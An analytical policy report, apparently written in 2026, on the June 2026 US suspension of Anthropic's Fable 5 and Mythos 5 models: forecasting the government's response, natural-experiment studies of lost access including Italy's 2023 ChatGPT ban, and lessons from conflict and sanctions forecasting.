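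The settlement didn't match the legal reason for the order. Lutnick had cited foreign military intelligence, but Fable 5 returned to users around the world. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address access by foreign nationals. The bypass, and the quarrel over how seriously Anthropic took it, seem to have mattered more than users' nationality. A forecaster who relied on the legal reason would have expected Fable 5 to return with nationality checks, as in the false report of 18 June.

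### Review before release

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that officials would approve customers case by case. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days later.

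The link between the order to Anthropic and this limited preview is moderate. The executive order had already provided for early access by trusted partners, so OpenAI might have agreed to something similar anyway. But it had just watched the government shut down a rival's flagship product, which surely made agreeing easier. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had no choice.

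Two anonymous sources made opposite predictions about how AI companies would respond. One told Axios on 13 June that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House, and called the result a de facto licensing regime. The other, a legal expert, told Bloomberg Government that companies might stop cooperating voluntarily if government tests could lead to a shutdown. By the end of June OpenAI had accepted a restricted launch and Anthropic had promised more cooperation, so the first prediction was closer to what happened. The second could still be right about behaviour that outsiders can't see, such as how readily companies tell officials about flaws in their models.

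The White House denied that it had approved GPT-5.6. An official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That describes the voluntary system accurately, but after 12 June a developer could hardly ignore the government's wishes.

The formal system is less closely linked to the order. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump had already given agencies until August to produce standard tests and a voluntary framework. The Center for AI Safety expects interventions like the one against Anthropic to become more frequent as AI improves. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from the order and how much from the growing capabilities that prompted it.

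### GLM-5.2

Z.ai offered subscribers its GLM-5.2 model from Saturday 13 June, the day after the shutdown, and published the weights three days later. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, announced the model under the slogan "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to market the model on certainty of supply, because nobody can withdraw a model that customers run themselves.

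Z.ai must have built the model before the order, since training a system with 744 billion parameters takes much longer than a day. At most, the order affected when and how the company launched it. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, the researcher Nathan Lambert finds the Saturday launch odd but suspects another motive, that Z.ai wanted to exploit the anger over Anthropic's hidden limits. Either the order or that anger could explain the slogan. The order therefore has a weak link to the model's existence and a moderate one to its marketing.

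GLM-5.2 was not a full replacement for Fable 5. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, from Tom's Hardware, reports scores on a test of office projects that would take people several weeks: 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. On that test, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 was a better substitute than GLM-5.2 for customers who lost Fable 5.

GLM-5.2 cost an average of $2.40 per task on the same test, compared with $31 for Fable 5. Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 42 per cent on 22 June. Good results and low prices would have attracted investors even without the order, so the rise is a poor measure of how much the order helped Z.ai.

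### European and Canadian calls for independence

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how European politicians reacted within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. By 15 June the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, had published *Dependence Day?* (2026), with proposals for more autonomy.

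Others drew different lessons from the shutdown. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that Europe should join an all-out race and suggested smaller models that need less computing power.

The speakers made these statements in response to the order, but most of the policies predated it. The European Commission published its sovereignty package nine days before the order. The package is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and bring about an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. The European Parliament had already replaced Google with a French search engine.

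Four days after the order, when Nolan wrote, the French AI company Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. The order probably didn't start those talks, though it may have helped Mistral's case.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told The Logic in June that the country should be "unapologetic about championing our champions". The link to the order is weak, because he may have spoken before it was issued and he cited French support for Mistral as his model.

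Contracts and budgets would be better evidence than speeches, but they need a baseline too. Before the order, ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* found real demand among large European organisations for a supplier like Mistral, but few contracts. Some of those customers would have signed in the second half of 2026 whatever the US government did.

### What a forecaster could have named on 11 June

By the morning of 11 June, before Amazon called the White House, the executive order was public and the Pentagon had already used an unusual legal label against Anthropic that year. Anthropic had also said openly that people would probably find ways round its safeguards. A well-informed forecaster could have concluded from this that the government might react harshly to a reported flaw, but not that it would do so the next day.

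Several people had foreseen parts of what happened. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) wrote in early June that the voluntary testing system had "mandatory implications". European officials had worried for months about a "kill switch" for American technology, and the Commission's package partly responded to that worry. On 10 June, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses of a different risk, that the government might see customer data Anthropic kept for safety monitoring.

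The government didn't need to compel Anthropic to submit its model, because it could use export controls to stop the company from supplying it. A forecaster could have considered this route, since the previous administration had issued a rule in January 2025 extending export controls to model weights. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* cites Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who said that existing national-security laws offered no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit their models. His argument was plausible and he may have been right, but it was a poor guide to whether the government could intervene. It was more useful to ask which existing powers officials might stretch, and whether anybody could stop them in time.

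The table gives a judgement of how easily the forecaster could have named each effect. The judgements from the third row on assume the forecaster had already thought of an order barring foreign nationals.

| Event | Clue by 11 June | Could a forecaster have named it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports a bypass | Anthropic's launch post | Yes, as very likely |
| The government bars foreign nationals | Pentagon dispute; earlier rule on weights | As a possibility, but not the date |
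| US users lose access too | No quick way to check nationality | Yes |
| Security experts protest | Defenders' use of Mythos | Yes |
| OpenAI limits its next release | Executive order's plan for trusted partners | Probably |
| A Chinese developer advertises open weights | Anger over hidden limits | Yes, but not a launch the next day |
| European politicians demand independence | Sovereignty package of 3 June | Yes, as almost certain |
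| Fable 5 returns worldwide with a stricter classifier | Anthropic's practice of updating its safeguards | The classifier, but not the 18 days |

Most of the responses were easy to name once somebody assumed the order, but the order itself was much harder to foresee. An analyst who gave it a 3 per cent chance, say, would have given each of its consequences a similarly low probability and might have left them all out of a report. That omission would have hurt customers who depended on Fable 5, because they could have prepared by testing their software with Opus 4.8. The testing would have cost little and also helped in an ordinary outage.

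## Natural experiments: what changed when access was cut off

Most customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could still use Opus 4.8. To measure what they lost by switching, a researcher has to estimate how much they would have done with Fable 5 over the same weeks. The suspension makes this easier because it was a natural experiment, in which some people lost a model and others kept their tools, regardless of what either group wanted.

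The usual method is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how an outcome changed among people who lost access, then subtracts the change over the same period among people who did not. Suppose programmers who lose a model go from finishing 90 per cent of their tasks on time to 84 per cent, while programmers who never used it go from 88 to 85 per cent. The first group fell by 6 points and the second by 3, so the estimated effect of losing the model is a 3-point drop. The second group's decline is subtracted because whatever caused it, such as a public holiday, probably slowed the first group too.

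The groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost access. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the cutoff.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, applied the method to programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and somebody can accept it into the project by merging it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming the model it used. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 around that time but never Fable 5.

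The table tracks pull requests opened by the 297 developers. The top row covers only those with a line crediting Claude, and the bottom row covers all of them.

| | 9–12 June, available | 15–30 June, suspended | 2–15 July, available again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named Fable 5 (%) | 82.3 | 0.9 | 26.9 |
| Merged within seven days (%) | 94.6 | 91.8 | 90.5 |

The bottom row shows why a comparison group is necessary. The merge rate fell by 2.8 points after access to Fable 5 ended and by another 1.3 points after it returned, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that both losing the model and getting it back lowered the rate.

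Hua compared pull requests that credited Claude during the suspension with those from the periods on either side, and subtracted the day-to-day changes among Opus 4.8 users. Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. As a check, Hua also compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out, when neither group had it. The gap between the groups changed by 2.6 points from one period to the other, which could be chance but is larger than the estimated effect of Fable 5.

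The 297 developers switched quickly. During the 19-day suspension, 74.6 per cent of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8. Hua suggests that the gap made little difference because the older model could already do most of the work developers hand over. Predicting customers' losses from the test scores would have overestimated the harm, at least in everyday programming.

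The merge rate had little room to rise, however, because the group was already merging 92.7 per cent of its pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95 per cent themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, and is weak evidence of the code's quality or how long it took to write.

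The amount of work is harder to interpret. Each developer opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned, so Hua concludes that the suspension did not slow them down. But this comparison leaves out the three days when they first had Fable 5, when Hua's totals imply almost ten pull requests a day. Some of that increase comes from how the group was selected, since it included only people who were active on those days, and some probably comes from developers trying out a new model. Some may also be a real gain that the suspension ended. Hua had no reliable comparison group for this outcome, so the data don't show how much each factor contributed.

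Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five other Anthropic model upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points after they switched to the newer model (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The developers chose when to switch, so this is not a natural experiment, but the narrower interval makes a large gain in the merge rate less likely.

These results come from an unusual sample of programming work, because only about 1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. They also don't cover the security teams that lost Mythos 5, for whom Opus 4.8 was a much poorer substitute.

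### Why use returned only in part

The terms of use had changed, so the fall from 82.3 to 26.9 per cent may not reflect lost trust. At launch, subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, according to AI Directory's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 public with safety limits*. When the model returned, Anthropic let them spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it and charged for anything beyond that. The company planned to keep this arrangement until 7 July but later extended it to 19 July (Willison, 2026), so it covered the whole of Hua's final period. If Fable 5 used up the allowance faster than Opus 4.8 did, half an allowance could cover much less than half of a developer's pull requests.

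The stricter classifier, with its extra false alarms, may also have put people off. Developers had new alternatives in Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released on 30 June, and GPT-5.6.

The starting figure was also unusually high because Hua selected developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, when many people were curious about it. Some would have gone back to a cheaper or more familiar model even without the suspension.

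The final figure may be too low because, after Fable 5 returned, a third of the group's pull requests credited Claude without naming a model. One developer who used a custom footer submitted 82 per cent of these. Excluding those from that developer, Fable 5's share would be about 37 per cent.

There is no sign that the group abandoned Anthropic's tools altogether. The group credited Claude in 6.7 per cent of its pull requests before Fable 5's release, 6.7 per cent during the suspension and 8.1 per cent afterwards. These shares are a rough guide, because the other pull requests don't show which tool, if any, the developer used. To test for lost trust, a researcher could study customers who paid by usage throughout, because the limit on subscribers' allowances did not apply to them.

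### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In an older case, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The company restored access on 28 April, after answering the authority's objections. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban suits a natural experiment because the regulator gave no warning and was enforcing privacy law rather than reacting to ChatGPT's economic effects.

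Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, those in Italy became about half as likely to publish a software release in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but the effect then disappeared. Releases are rare, and the study found no significant change in total activity, or in any measure for users who listed no organisation.

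Many Italians looked for ways round the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a scale of 0 to 100, though the effect faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, rose by just under 10 per cent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had produced less because they were busy finding workarounds. That is plausible, but the search and Tor figures cover all internet users, so they cannot show what the programmers were doing.

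Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced Italian users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems. The researchers suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners faulty code that took a long time to correct, although it may just have distracted them.

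*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole of Italy's ban, and measured their output in new projects, code contributions and pull requests. Italian output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Italian beginners' output fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, though the remaining gap was not statistically significant. More experienced users' output did not change significantly. Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result is less certain.

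The two later studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether the ban helped or hurt beginners. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period to judge, because software takes longer than that to design, write and test. This can't fully explain the difference, because they estimate that Italian output was 7.9 per cent lower in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall.

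The studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. A programmer could work on just as many days and still get less done. Kreitmeir and Raschky also classed about half their users as less experienced, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the quarter with the newest accounts as beginners. The reported boost to beginners is also fragile. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for having tested many outcomes, the rise in their main measure of output was no longer significant, though the rise in accepted changes remained so.

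Bonabi and colleagues' study is the better guide to a ban of several weeks because it covers one from beginning to end, but its weekly estimates are noisy. The fall was 7.9 per cent in the first week, small and not significant in the next two, and 7.4 per cent in the fourth, so it is unclear whether Italians adapted within days, as the first study suggested.

WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) summarises a study by Bertomeu and colleagues, which compared the stock market values of Italian firms and concluded that the ban hurt productivity and changed how investors behaved. Share prices reflect expectations, so the study is weaker evidence of lost output than the records of what programmers did.

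### Outages and age limits

Accidental outages of AI services also give researchers many short cut-offs to study. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu then examined automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of each new trading program and the trades it makes.

On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by about a third. It was again down by a third two days later, then rose to 23 per cent above normal on the third day. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, so the rebound had made up only part of the loss by then. Programs that were already running traded as usual. Once Wu limited the influence of a few accounts that released programs in bulk, the same group's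 releases of other kinds of program did not fall either, so a general breakdown of the network is unlikely to explain the drop.

A few hours without one provider had a clearer effect than 19 days without Fable 5. This may be because the two studies measured different outcomes, but the length of the interruption may also matter. Programmers who expect a service to return that afternoon can wait, but an indefinite suspension forces them to switch. Blockchain records don't show which AI tools people use, so Wu could not check whether they waited or switched.

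During an outage, users also keep what they have already learned. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. A study of a short outage could therefore underestimate how much the tool had helped.

Other restrictions affect people's private lives. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes how Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and later removed their access to open-ended chats. Such an age limit could support a natural experiment, because researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over 18. They would have to measure effects on things like loneliness or sleep rather than output.

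### Losing one model or a whole class of tool

When Fable 5 disappeared, developers could choose another model in the same program, so *q* in the earlier substitution calculation was close to 1 for everyday coding. Italians who lost ChatGPT had more trouble finding a replacement, though researchers disagree about what they could still use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither was available in Europe yet, since Bard launched there in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Their account is more convincing because it gives specific dates.

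Italians could still pay for GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed lines of code. To see whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the supported languages and by 8.5 per cent in the others. Switching to Copilot would make output fall less in the supported languages, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

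The two cases fit the idea that losing a whole class of tool does more damage than losing its best model. They don't show how much more, because a 1.4-point change in the share of work merged isn't comparable with a 6.4 per cent fall in the amount of work. The developers in Hua's study were also early adopters, while the Italian sample included many programmers who had never used ChatGPT, so the loss among Italians who did use it was probably larger than 6.4 per cent.

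Losing every leading coding model today would almost certainly be worse than the Italian ban. In 2023 programmers mostly asked ChatGPT questions and copied its answers, whereas current tools can write entire pull requests. Such a loss could happen without a government order, because several AI providers can depend on the same cloud company. Among disruptions for which providers gave a cause, Wu traced 27 per cent to cloud services they depended on.

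### Effects that these comparisons miss

Difference-in-differences works best for effects that appear quickly and only among the people who lost access. Investment is slow, since a company that decides after a suspension to buy its own servers or sign a contract with a second supplier may need months to do it. Hua's study of the suspension ends on 15 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, so it would miss nearly all such decisions.

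A comparison of users also does not measure the effects of governments' responses. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June order, the French president joined politicians who warned Europe against depending on models it could suddenly lose. If France spends more on its own AI as a result, the spending will affect programmers who never used Fable 5 as much as those who did. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference, even if the spending changed both groups' work a great deal.

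A cut-off can also affect the comparison group. Fable 5's users may have slowed Opus 4.8 down for everyone when they moved to it. Hua subtracts any slowdown that both groups shared. This is the right way to estimate what Fable 5 did for its users, but it leaves out real harm the order caused. Something similar may have happened in 2023 if French programmers had to wait for code from Italian colleagues. If the ban had reduced Italian output by 8 per cent and French output by 2 per cent, the estimated effect would have been only about 6 percentage points.

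Competition can spread effects even more widely. In July, Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions instead of charging for all use separately. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributes this mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, the release of GPT-5.6 Sol improved the terms for all Anthropic subscribers on those plans, including those who had never used it.

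Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a more distant comparison group, such as developers who use no Anthropic products. But those developers probably differ more from Fable 5's users in their work and habits, so it is less likely that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

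## What carries over from conflict analysis and what does not

In response to the June 2026 order, officials and Anthropic bargained over the terms on which Fable 5 could return, while programmers, investors and rival companies made their own choices without consulting anyone. Conflict analysis suits the bargaining much better than the separate choices.

### Disputes between a few parties

A standoff between a government and a developer resembles the disputes in Green and Armstrong's experiments, which also had interacting parties and a short list of possible decisions. On 13 June an organiser could have written roles for the Commerce Department, the White House, Anthropic and Amazon. The government's options for the end of the month might have been to lift the order, let only vetted users back, keep the order in full or extend it to other developers. A dispute between the United States and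 China over chips also fits, although each player would have to represent a whole government whose departments may disagree.

An analyst of such a dispute asks what each side loses while the dispute lasts, what each can do without an agreement, and what precedent each wants to avoid. In June, Anthropic had lost the use of its best product and the government had cut American security teams off from Mythos 5, so both had a reason to settle quickly.

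Research on economic sanctions supports this way of thinking. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies which found that imposed sanctions achieve their aims in about a quarter of cases. When researchers also count threats, targets change their policies in more than half the cases. A target that would give in under sanctions has good reason to give in to the threat, so governments impose sanctions mostly on targets determined to hold out.

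A list of AI restrictions would have the same bias if it included only formal orders. It would omit OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a researcher using it would underestimate how often developers comply.

The review also reports that threats are more effective if the demand is precise and the target expects heavy costs. Sanctions are less effective if the two sides expect further conflicts, presumably because a target that gives in once looks weaker the next time. The United States and China both expect more disputes over technology, so a forecaster should not count on chip controls to win lasting concessions.

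### Crowds and diffuse outcomes

Role-playing seems to work because each player has to respond to the others. Users, criminals and investors never meet to negotiate, and nobody can speak for all of them. Five people playing "the users" in a simulation might agree on a decision, but real users make thousands of separate ones. Some US firms, for example, are moving work to Chinese models to save money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading US model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

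Forecasters can instead estimate how many people will respond, using methods such as Delphi, or simulate a large crowd. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency team. The researchers simulated a graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents, each controlled by a language model, that moved around and passed on messages during various emergencies. The emergency team used the results to train volunteers, revise evacuation procedures and plan infrastructure. Li and colleagues present the simulation as a way to prepare and do not claim that it predicts what a real crowd would do.

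They recommend starting with scenarios that people can check against reality. Someone simulating how customers respond to losing an AI model could first try to reproduce the Fable 5 suspension, when the programmers in Hua's study moved mostly to Opus 4.8. If the simulated programmers did something else, we would have little reason to trust the simulation on a new case.

Some effects have no single moment of decision. For example, customers lose trust in a country's suppliers gradually, through many small choices, so an organiser cannot list the possible decisions. A forecaster can instead use a measurable proxy, such as the share of European public contracts for AI services that US companies win in 2027.

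The forecast should then give a probability for each of several ranges, as researchers who forecast wars have learned to do. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) point out in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that 87 per cent of the monthly figures for countries are zero, so an average can hide a small chance of disaster. For example, a 60 per cent chance of two deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths both give an average of 1.2, but a government would prepare for them differently. Severe misuse of AI is probably similar, with many quiet months and a small chance of a very bad one.

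### Leverage that expires

A government or company has leverage in a dispute as long as it can withhold something the other side needs. Control over ASML's best chipmaking machines has given the United States and its allies leverage over China for years, but a lead in AI models may last only months.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind. Narrow tasks are easier than complete attacks, and the institute warns that the result does not predict how later models will do. But if a government takes six months to negotiate limits on a closed model, criminals may be able to use an open-weight model instead by the time the limits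 are agreed.

Some people will wait much longer than others for a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this difference. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders with few resources often cannot. The model gives each group a constant yearly rate, *λ*, of finding an adequate substitute. The probability that a group has one after *t* years is then

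1 − exp(−*λt*)

where exp is the exponential function. Commey's starting values for *λ* are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, the attackers would have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. With these values, a restriction would delay the defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at.

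This does not mean that the developer should release the model, because casual misusers would seldom find a substitute themselves and so gain almost the full benefit of a release. Any of the four policies in Commey's model, from controlled access to open weights with few limits, can come out best depending on the values Commey chooses. The rates are assumptions too, so Commey's model is more useful for showing what to measure than for choosing a policy.

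The groups' waiting times are also independent in the model, which is unrealistic because one open-weight release can give attackers and defenders the same substitute on the same day. A forecaster should estimate a separate waiting time for each group, then revise all of them when a rival releases a strong AI model.

### Responses within days

The US government issued its order a day after Amazon reported the bypass. Green allowed 40 hours just to write the description of a conflict, before role-playing begins. An organiser who started work on 12 June could have forecast the terms of Fable 5's return, but not the order.

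Conflict early warning works on a much slower timescale. In the 2023/24 VIEWS competition, researchers used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The whole dispute over Fable 5 would have fitted between the end of the data and the first month forecast. Timing is hard to predict even at that pace. The models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), one of the entries, predicted where deaths would occur better than when.

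The obvious remedy is to prepare before a launch. A developer knows its release date and can guess which disputes are likely, so it can write the roles and options in advance and change the details when a dispute begins. It can also forecast how the government would respond to a serious bypass without predicting when somebody will find one.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Parties to a dispute can often trade concessions, such as lifting a tariff in return for an export licence, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot offer to take them back. Ministers in RAND's European exercises lost their leverage for this reason when an open-weight rival appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies which build an open-weight model into their products also inherit its flaws. The forecast therefore has to come before publication, while it can still affect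 the decision.

A developer can also give defenders early access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Commey notes that this creates a real head start only if defenders put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the rates are constant, the probability of that is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their work, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the early-access period in years. The table keeps *λ* at 0.95 and uses invented values for the rest.

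| Average time defenders need | Early-access period | Chance of a real head start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | No public release | 68% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 57% |

In this example, doubling the speed of repairs helps slightly more than doubling the early-access period, and it doesn't delay anyone else's access. Even without a public release, defenders fail about a third of the time because attackers find another route first. The defenders' true chance of success would be lower if one of the selected organisations leaked the model, a possibility Commey's calculation leaves out.

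### Few cases, many of them linked

Conflict forecasters have a long record to learn from. The VIEWS organisers gave competitors monthly data going back to 1990. The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) used only the pattern of past violence in space and time, yet it beat VIEWS's 2020 system, which also used political and economic data. Its success depended on decades of data about violence. Nobody has a comparable record of AI releases and restrictions. Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasters of artificial general intelligence have too few settled predictions to check how reliable their probabilities are.

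Many of the existing cases are also connected. The Pentagon's ban, the June order and the limited release of GPT-5.6 involved the same administration within a few months, and the companies could learn from each dispute before the next. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* cases all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

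independent cases. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two independent ones.

Experts who use structured analogies should look for cases in other industries and periods, and an organiser could count several cases from the same dispute as one. Imagining many cases evidently does not make up for having few real ones. Green and Armstrong tried this as an easier alternative, asking students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and say how many would end in each way. The students' forecasts were right 33 per cent of the time, the same as those of students who just picked the most likely decision.

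### Technical facts and causes of harm

Role players and experts both rely on a written description, which may be wrong if only the developer knows the facts. In June, for example, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much the bypass unlocked. An organiser could have given half the groups the officials' account and the other half Anthropic's. If both halves had reached the same decision, the disagreement would have mattered little to the forecast.

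Governments can also test models themselves, as the British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did with Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out after the model's release on 16 July but before the publication of its weights, due by 27 July, so the testers needed no more than 11 days. But the model was already available to them. Outsiders can test a closed model before its release only if the developer lets them.

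The cause of a harm may be even harder to establish. After a cyberattack, investigators may not know which model the attackers used or whether they needed one. A government could then act against the wrong party, as players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game might have done. Forecasters also could not tell whether they had been right.

Felbermayr and colleagues describe a similar problem with trade sanctions, which can change how the target trades with countries that did not join them. In one study, ignoring these changes distorted the estimated direct effect on trade by more than 50 per cent. Someone who measured the effect of a restriction on an AI developer by comparing the developer's customers with a foreign rival's could make the same mistake, because the restriction may also help the rival.

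Effects are easier to trace if somebody decides beforehand what to measure. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for Chatham House, urge governments to develop a measure of both the success of sanctions and their unintended consequences. They also want a "plan B" from the start that allows for escalation. A government that restricts an AI model could similarly begin by recording how many serious incidents involve that model and its likely substitutes.

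### Forecasts that change behaviour

A warning that criminals will exploit a flaw looks mistaken if defenders repair the flaw in time. Green and Armstrong list such preventive action among the reasons experts seldom learn from their forecasts. A prediction can also provoke a response, as when Chinese companies stockpiled chips because they expected tighter controls.

Forecasters could correct for this if they knew what people did with their forecasts, but they often don't. According to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but the researchers rarely learn how, because the subject is politically sensitive. If a predicted war doesn't break out, they may not be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or somebody acted on it.

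One solution is to agree on the action in advance. VIEWS is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a procedure that would feed its conflict forecasts automatically into decisions about aid. The researchers would then know what each forecast had led to. An AI developer could likewise announce that it will delay a release if the estimated risk of serious misuse passes a certain level. If nobody will commit to an action, a forecaster can record two probabilities, one if people act on the warning and one if they ignore it.

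### Is the difference only one of degree?

People who study war and sanctions could object that they already face almost all of these problems. When Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, households rushed to withdraw their savings and the rouble fell sharply, without anyone negotiating with savers or currency traders. China and India's share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26 per cent in 2021 to close to 75 per cent in early 2023. Sanctioned countries also adapt, as Iran did by raising production in some branches of farming by up to 30 per cent. Governments hide what they know in every war, and encryption software spread across borders long before anyone published the weights of a language model. On this view, AI adds speed and scale to familiar problems, so forecasters should learn from the 1,547 sanctions cases since 1950 that researchers have collected.

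The objection is largely right. But if the problems are the same, forecasters of AI should expect to make the same kinds of errors, and those errors have been large.

In March 2022 the World Bank forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 11 per cent that year, and Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research forecast 12 per cent. The eventual estimate was a contraction of 2.1 per cent. Economics Observatory's *How have the forecasts on the effect of sanctions on Russia held up* argues that the fair comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Before the invasion, the World Bank had expected growth of 4.3 per cent, so output ended up about 6 points below that forecast. The World Bank's March forecast implied a shortfall more than twice as large. The actual shortfall also includes the effects of the war itself, not just those of sanctions.

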